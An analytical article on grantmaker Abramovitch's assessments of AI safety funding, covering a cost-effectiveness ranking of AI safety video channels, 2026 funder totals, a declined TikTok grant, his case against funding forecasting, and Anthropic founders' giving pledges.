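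Abramovitch had earlier declined to fund Trazzi's TikTok work because of its cost, and he sensed that Trazzi suspected him of bias. He said he had planned the study before Trazzi asked for money and had not adjusted the weights to make Trazzi look worse. He admitted to a general bias against projects he sees as free-spending, and thought it was good to keep evaluators separate from the projects they evaluate. There's no sign that he rigged anything, but someone who has already judged a project too expensive shouldn't set a subjective score that can change its result tenfold.

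Rational Animations' ranking holds up despite all this. The channel, which makes polished animated films, had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined, and it came eighth both with and without the quality scores. Trazzi and others thought it deserved a better score, but a modest increase wouldn't make up for its costs.

### Short clips and long videos

Dickens thought counting minutes favoured long videos, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar. He also combined the two measures by taking the geometric mean of each channel's views and minutes per dollar, both relative to the average.

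| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Short clips come first by views and fifth by the combined score. Dickens used the original TikTok minutes; with the corrected ones, the clips would come first on both measures. This counts against the study's conclusion that short videos are not among the most cost-effective, which would then rest almost entirely on the 0.1 that Abramovitch gave to the one short-video channel on the list. He later said that he wanted to make only "a very weak claim" about the best length.

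Whether clips deserve a low score depends partly on how much each extra minute of viewing is worth. Dickens thought the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. His answer implies that a minute of the long video is worth more than half as much as a minute of the short one, so he accepts some decline in value per minute, but not a steep one. He also asked when anyone had acted on a video of a minute or less.

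Spartz offered some evidence from advertising, where he earns about $4 per thousand views on a 10-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one, so the later minutes are worth less to advertisers. But he also said that a view of a short clip earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long video, and a 30-second clip is 20 times shorter than a 10-minute video. By that standard, counting minutes isn't a bad approximation. However, ad revenue only measures what views are worth to advertisers, and Matt Brooks argued that clips mainly make viewers' feeds show more videos on the subject. If so, clips deserve some of the credit for minutes later watched on channels with longer videos.

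### Averages and growth

Abramovitch acknowledged that the study measures what channels have achieved per dollar on average, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar would do. A channel might do very well on its current budget and have no use for a larger one.

Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, also objected to the use of past results, saying that comparing a new channel's first-year costs with its first-year audience makes it look worse than one that has had ten years to grow. Dickens agreed, although Doom Debates came last in all his rankings. Abramovitch replied that every creator would predict impressive growth, and that past results were the fairest measure. But he told donors to consider growth when they decide what to fund.

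A new channel's early results can also overstate how well it will do later. AI in Context, which belongs to the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, earned its high ranking with one very successful video about a scenario called AI 2027. Chana Messinger, who works on the channel, warned that the next video would probably do less well. By the end of 2025, the first video had cost $0.11 per hour of viewing time and the second had cost $0.39. Both are cheap, but a donor relying on the first figure would have expected the second video to get more than three times as much viewing time per dollar as it did.

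This matters most for pitches to fund new creators. Mox, the San Francisco venue, proposed a three-month fellowship for 20 emerging video-makers, arguing that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes. That figure comes from channels that already have an audience. Jamie Harris pointed out that anyone assessing video as a whole should also count channels that collapsed or never caught on, and a fellowship for beginners would presumably produce some of those.

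### From watching to acting

A commenter called lilly asked why anyone should care about viewer-minutes. Health economists count years of healthy life because people value those years for their own sake. A viewer-minute matters only if it leads to something else, so she compared it to a bednet handed out rather than a case of malaria averted. GiveWell can put a value on bednets because researchers have tested their effect on malaria, but nobody has done the equivalent for AI safety videos.

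Abramovitch didn't reply to her, but he had told Kaufman that a donor is really trying to buy "engagement/thought or career change or protests or letters to the government". He treated minutes as a rough proxy for these. That might work if a minute were about equally likely to lead to action on every channel, but there is some evidence that it isn't.

In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations posted a video asking viewers to email legislators using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI that got 1.4 million views but, according to Trazzi, led to far fewer emails. He attributed the difference to Siliconversations spending its whole video asking people to write. He proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who take the requested action, but acknowledged that this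 would neglect videos that start someone on a career change lasting years. He also suggested comparing channels only with others that have the same purpose, such as introducing newcomers to the subject or informing people who already work in the field.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which mostly works through newspapers, surveys people to find out whether an article or video changed their minds. Its founder, Otto Barten, reported that on average 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still thought so later. He estimated that it had persuaded 1.8 million people and received 254 minutes of attention per dollar before adjusting for quality. The total number of people persuaded is uncertain because it relies on newspaper circulation, which he thought might overstate readership. The surveys still improve on the study's method because they measure the audience's views instead of relying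 on an evaluator's opinion of the video.

80,000 Hours thinks an hour spent watching its videos could be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it most wants to reach and probably pay less attention, though fewer of them would have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. It doesn't have good data on whether the videos change what people do. Because this estimate spans a hundredfold range, the differences between most channels in Abramovitch's ranking don't mean very much.

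### What came next

Abramovitch planned to cover podcasts, books, articles and open letters next, and eventually to compare communication with training programmes, policy work and research. He added one film, Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, to the unadjusted figures two weeks after publication, but the larger plan seems to have stalled. When someone asked in April 2026 what Manifund had published, Chen replied under Trazzi's question that the YouTube study was out and nothing else was coming. For training programmes, others had already built models for the Center for AI Safety that measured benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", which Abramovitch could have used as a starting point.

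He gave $5,000 to a follow-up project, Measuring the Epistemic Cost-Effectiveness of AI Safety Content. According to Manifund's project page, its organisers planned to hold eight watch parties in Berkeley to see how much viewers understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments, four experts would check the scoring rules, and the team would publish its data and code. The results could have replaced some of Abramovitch's guesses about fidelity, though people who attend AI safety watch parties in Berkeley are not typical YouTube viewers. Neither the data nor the results appear to be public, and Abramovitch has posted nothing about the grant on his Manifund profile.

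## Does he think AI safety is short of money?

Abramovitch complained about the cost of AI safety work long before he tried to measure what it achieved. In 2023, he told a reader that work on existential risk already had more money than it could use. He added that he doubted many organisations in the field were "fundamentally constrained on dollars", and that several could spend a lot less and get about the same results.

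An organisation is funding-constrained if it would achieve clearly more with more money. This is separate from whether it wastes money, since a wasteful group might still do more good with a larger budget. Abramovitch's idea of frugality is fairly extreme. One of the charities he supported that year, Animal Ethics, had 40 people and a total budget of $200,000 by his account, which is what Apollo Research budgeted for a single researcher. Presumably many of the 40 were volunteers or worked part-time. But he gave as much to Rethink Priorities as to Animal Ethics because he valued its research, even though he had heard that it paid its staff quite highly.

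Michael Dickens quoted the claim in 2024 when explaining his own donations. He basically agreed with it, but thought some organisations did need money and were among the most promising. He mostly meant groups pressing governments to slow or pause AI development. Dickens guessed that it would cost around $100 billion to work out how to make advanced AI do what people intend, and that the world would spend about $1 billion. From these numbers, which he admitted were made up, he estimated that a donation to policy work did about three times as much good as one to research. These exceptions matter most to a donor, but the two men don't disagree by much, since Abramovitch had only denied that *many* organisations needed money.

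Apollo was Abramovitch's own exception, which he had liked partly because it might learn to use more than $20 million a year. He seems to have thought the field lacked good organisations more than it lacked money. That view is consistent, but stating it as "there is enough money" is risky, because a donor who took that literally would have passed over the group he rated most highly.

### Funding in 2026

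There is much more money now. The table gives some of the estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
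| LTFF and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million |

With the smaller funders included, total funding rises in a year from about $570 million to about $1.85 billion. The second figure is probably too high, because it includes some money twice and Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks. But even if it is a third too high, funding has more than doubled.

Coefficient also seems to be looking for more projects to fund. In September 2026 it invited people to found new AI safety organisations, offering $200,000 to start and possibly $200 million or more to expand. This fits Abramovitch's view that the field is short of organisations.

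Small projects have a harder time getting money. In 2026 Abramovitch became one of the first three reviewers for a $1 million grant round. *Find funding fast*, a Manifund newsletter, says the round aimed to help with the small grants that existing funders neglect. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, and 33 of those received an average of about $30,000. Funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost less than $2 million, around a thousandth of what the field expects to receive this year. Good small projects can therefore go unfunded while the field as a whole has plenty of money, probably because few funders have time to look at them. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has since taken on much of this work, and by November Manifund had counted 1,276 grants from it, worth $9.15 million.

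Dickens's point about policy is harder to check, because these totals don't show how much goes to campaigns to slow AI down.

### The TikTok refusal

Abramovitch showed his views on pay most clearly when he refused to fund Michaël Trazzi's TikTok channel in August 2025, a few weeks before the video study. Trazzi wanted $40,000 to post one to three clips a day for 20 weeks, mostly excerpts from interviews about AI. In Manifund's *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel*, Trazzi explained that this came to about $100,000 a year, roughly what he could earn as a machine learning engineer in France. In his best case, a thousand views would cost $4, compared with $5–15 for advertising on TikTok. In his more cautious case, they would cost about $6, no cheaper than the cheapest adverts.

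Abramovitch asked whether this was really a full-time job. He said he judges a grant by its impact per dollar and by what it would reasonably cost someone else to do the same work. He wasn't sure about the first here and planned to study it. On the second, he was "pretty confident" that he could get four to five times the impact by paying students, or EAs in poorer countries. He didn't think people at charities should barely cover their expenses, but he also didn't think they should be paid the most they could earn elsewhere, a figure he suspected people exaggerate. He apologised for singling Trazzi out, since he had the same complaint about many AI safety projects.

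Trazzi said he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts for good clips and another two or three editing them. He had underpaid himself on an earlier documentary, drawing a salary for about two of the eight or nine months he worked on it, and had decided he couldn't keep doing that. A cheaper replacement would need months to build an audience and might fail. The job also required someone who understood both AI and short videos, and he had found few such people. Safety organisations already paid him this rate for video work, and companies paid about 30% more.

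Drew Spartz of AI Species agreed that the work was highly skilled. He had talked to about 100 EAs interested in making media and put Trazzi in the top five. He said a video 10% better than its competitors might get ten times as many views, so a small difference in skill can outweigh a large difference in pay. Spartz makes videos for a living too, so he has some interest in how much donors think the work is worth. Austin Chen thought EA should pay people a lot more in general, and donated a small amount.

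Abramovitch conceded that he would have to pay for a replacement's slow start, but still thought the average EA interested in the subject could do the job. In one early two-week period, Trazzi's clips got 2.4 million views, more than twice his best case, at about $1.70 per thousand. Abramovitch's estimate would hold only if someone paid a fifth as much could have reached just as many people.

The second test is still useful, because a project can do a lot of good and still be overpriced. Its weakness is that it compares a real project with a cheaper one that nobody is running. Turning Trazzi down leads to cheaper clips only if someone finds the cheaper workers, trains them and pays for the ones who fail. Abramovitch's budget could have paid for a trial, but none of his Manifund grants has gone to one.

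### Matching campaigns and a new fund

When Abramovitch gave to the Tarbell Center, he said he was not a fan of matching campaigns, in which a donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar that others give. He also disliked charities trying very hard to find donors other than Open Philanthropy. He called both "a sort of tragedy of the commons". He didn't elaborate, but presumably he meant that each charity gains by competing for the same donors while the movement as a whole only loses time. This is less convincing when a campaign brings in people who wouldn't otherwise have given, or when a charity would collapse if its one large funder lost interest.

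Jaeson Booker, a software engineer and AI safety researcher, made the second point in *The AI Safety Research Fund*, his 2025 proposal on Manifund for a new fund that would raise money outside EA and make small, early grants. Abramovitch asked him which gaps the existing funders left, what important work was going unfunded as a result, and which donors would give to AI safety but weren't doing so.

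Booker had decent answers to the first two questions. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, had nearly closed for lack of money. The LTFF had turned down Apart Research, a group that had done well with its previous grant, because the fund was short of money. Grantees also faced slow decisions and sudden losses, such as the collapse of the FTX Future Fund. On the third question, he hoped to raise money from small monthly donations and from wealthy people outside the movement, but didn't name any. Neel Nanda asked why donors should trust Booker's judgment over that of existing grantmakers. Ryan Kidd asked why the new fund wouldn't lack money and good grantmakers, as the old ones did. Booker had shown that promising groups do run out of money, but not that a new fund was the best way to help them.

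### The case against forecasting

Abramovitch's longest argument about wasted money is *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, which he published in 2026 after keeping it in his drafts for three years. Forecasting here means putting probabilities on future events and keeping score, often by betting on a prediction market. He was the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year and was still eighth more than two years after he stopped. He has also made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket, where people bet real money. He mentions this to show that he is arguing against his own interest, since he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. His record shows that he can forecast, but not whether forecasts help governments and charities make better decisions.

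His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People should start with a problem and then look for a tool that solves it. Supporters of forecasting start with the tool, much as supporters of blockchain do.
2. EA donors have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and people in the movement have spent thousands of person-years on it. That is enough for results to show.
3. Other causes can point to results, such as hens out of cages, lives saved from malaria, and AI bills that passed or nearly passed. He knows of no forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters.
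4. It can make sense to fund long shots in the hope of a huge success, but only if donors stop when the success doesn't come.
5. Donors have carried on because forecasting is fun and has become part of EA culture. Moving a market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world's knowledge, when it is mostly a game.

He concludes that forecasting is fine as a hobby but should not be a major target for donations. He adds that if it were very useful, donors would mostly be paying for forecasts on important questions, but much of the money has gone to platforms. Platforms hardly need donations, since investors have put billions into Polymarket and its rival Kalshi.

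The $100 million is a rough total. He corrected one part of it after someone at the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, said the centre had never received millions in funding and earned most of its income from clients. But the argument would be almost as strong with half the sum, and it depends much more on the third premise.

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), challenged that premise. He has an obvious interest, since by Abramovitch's account FRI has received tens of millions of dollars in grants. Rosenberg said that FRI's work had informed AI companies' policies on when a more powerful model needs stronger safeguards, and that it had advised senior US national security officials, but that he couldn't share most of the details. His one public example was a tournament in which forecasters predicted that AI would soon master most existing tests,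 which helped persuade Coefficient to fund better ones. He thought it fairer to compare FRI with think tanks, whose benefits are also hard to trace, than with charities that hand out bednets. He also acknowledged that both experts and forecasters with excellent records had often underestimated AI progress, and that he had "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether the research would have enough impact.

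Abramovitch answered that it is difficult to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it, and that Rosenberg should assume he himself would overrate forecasting. The advice is reasonable but doesn't address the example. One grant programme is some return on tens of millions of dollars, but not much. The confidential cases could be much better, but outsiders can't tell. Another commenter worried that FRI's influence might have made companies' policies worse, because the forecasters in its tournament had put the risk of extinction from AI at only 1%. Rosenberg replied that the work with companies mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where these forecasters and the specialists tend to agree.

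Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, gave a more concrete defence of forecasting. Researchers can use forecasts to decide how many people an experiment needs, which could save a lot of money. Abramovitch had suggested that asking three smart people would be more useful than consulting a crowd. Vivalt replied that asking a few experts is itself forecasting, and that research on forecasting shows how to do it better. In her data, averaging people's answers cut the error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about 60%. Abramovitch considered her reply one of the two best he had received, and her platform one of the more interesting uses of forecasting, but doubted that it would catch on as much as she hoped.

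Several critics agreed that donors had spent too much on platforms and wanted them to fund work that helps institutions use forecasts. Abramovitch compared this to a startup that blames poor sales on its marketing, and said that very useful products, such as chatbots, spread quickly by themselves. His critic on LessWrong replied that seatbelts and vaccines didn't spread that way. The same critic argued that if another $10 million would do $20 million worth of good, donors should spend it even if the first $100 million was wasted. That is right in principle, and it is probably the best objection to cutting off all funding. But past failures make it less likely that the next $10 million will do that much good.

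His position on AI 2027, a scenario in which AI outpaces its human developers within a few years, is less clear. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, asked whether Abramovitch's criticism of forecasting covered it. Abramovitch said he mostly meant collecting many people's probabilities on precise questions, but also other kinds of forecasting, including AI 2027. He expects its predictions to prove wrong even with twice as much time, and thinks AI safety people will then look like the boy who cried wolf. In the scenario, most staff at the leading AI company can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027, and robots fill large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Abramovitch offered to bet that robots would cover less than 20% of the ocean by the end of 2032. Lifland put the chance of their reaching 20% by then at only about one in three, but thought people would still give its writers some credit if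 events followed the scenario a few years late.

This differs from the post's complaint that forecasts don't change anything. AI 2027 changed what many people think and talk about. If it turns out to be badly wrong, it will have been influential and harmful, which is worse than having no effect but doesn't fit the third premise.

Funders have partly moved towards Abramovitch's position. Coefficient closed its Forecasting Fund, which had granted $15.9 million in 2025, though he still expected it to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. But Manifold reported in November 2026 that donors had agreed to give it $275,000 through a new grant round. Abramovitch had once called an LTFF grant to Manifold one of the fund's worst, because the company already had investors.

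In 2023 he had made a forecasting grant to Tolga Bilge, a member of a leading forecasting team, despite already believing that forecasting received ten times too much money. According to Manifund's *Forecasting treaty on artificial intelligence safety and cooperation TAISC*, the team had estimated how far two policies would reduce the risk from AI: a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a treaty banning large training runs. The $9,000 was for improving the forecasts and the draft treaty, and included $3,000 for a website. Abramovitch said he mainly opposed "blind funding" of platforms, whereas this project could inform an actual decision. It was also cheap, because everyone was working for less than the market rate or for nothing. His main worry was that the numbers might be guesses that only looked rigorous. The grant fits his later argument fairly well, since Bilge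 started with a problem and used forecasting to help with it.

### Anthropic's founders and staff

AI safety may soon have far more money, depending on what people at Anthropic do with their shares. The company's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, October 2026) reported that the company described the pledge as voluntary and revocable in its stock market filing. At the November IPO price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

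Abramovitch doesn't trust the founders to give their money away. He knew of nothing that legally bound them to, and thinks very few people who promise to give away large fortunes follow through. He knew several founders had old ties to EA, but said they had spent years distancing themselves from it. He would be more impressed if they sold $1 billion of stock between them and gave away the proceeds now.

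He has more faith in some of the employees. He knows many of them, considers some dedicated EAs, and has already seen a few start giving. Some have also made binding agreements to donate part of their stock, which the company will match. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, put the match at up to three to one. Abramovitch therefore wants to estimate future donations by adding up what particular people are likely to give, without counting the founders' promises. When someone suggested that his remarks might put off donors at Anthropic, he replied that he didn't need their money and thought too highly of the employees to believe they would react that way.

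Abramovitch offered to bet at even odds that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. To count, donations would have to be reported by Amodei himself and actually transferred. If the founders hold roughly equal stakes, each pledge is worth about $16 billion, so Amodei would have to give away about a sixteenth of his by then. That isn't a very good test of whether he will keep his word. Pollard reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and if the founders face similar limits, Amodei could fall short simply by taking a few months to decide. A gift to any US tax-exempt charity counts, so he could also reach the threshold by putting $1 billion into his own foundation, even if none of it had reached a working charity.

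Some of this money will also go to causes other than AI safety, since charities working on global health and animal welfare are hoping for it too. Some EAs also worry that donors who got rich from Anthropic will favour the company's view of AI. Those donors might then give least to groups that want to slow AI down, which Dickens thought needed money most. One funder, the Astralis Foundation, already refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.
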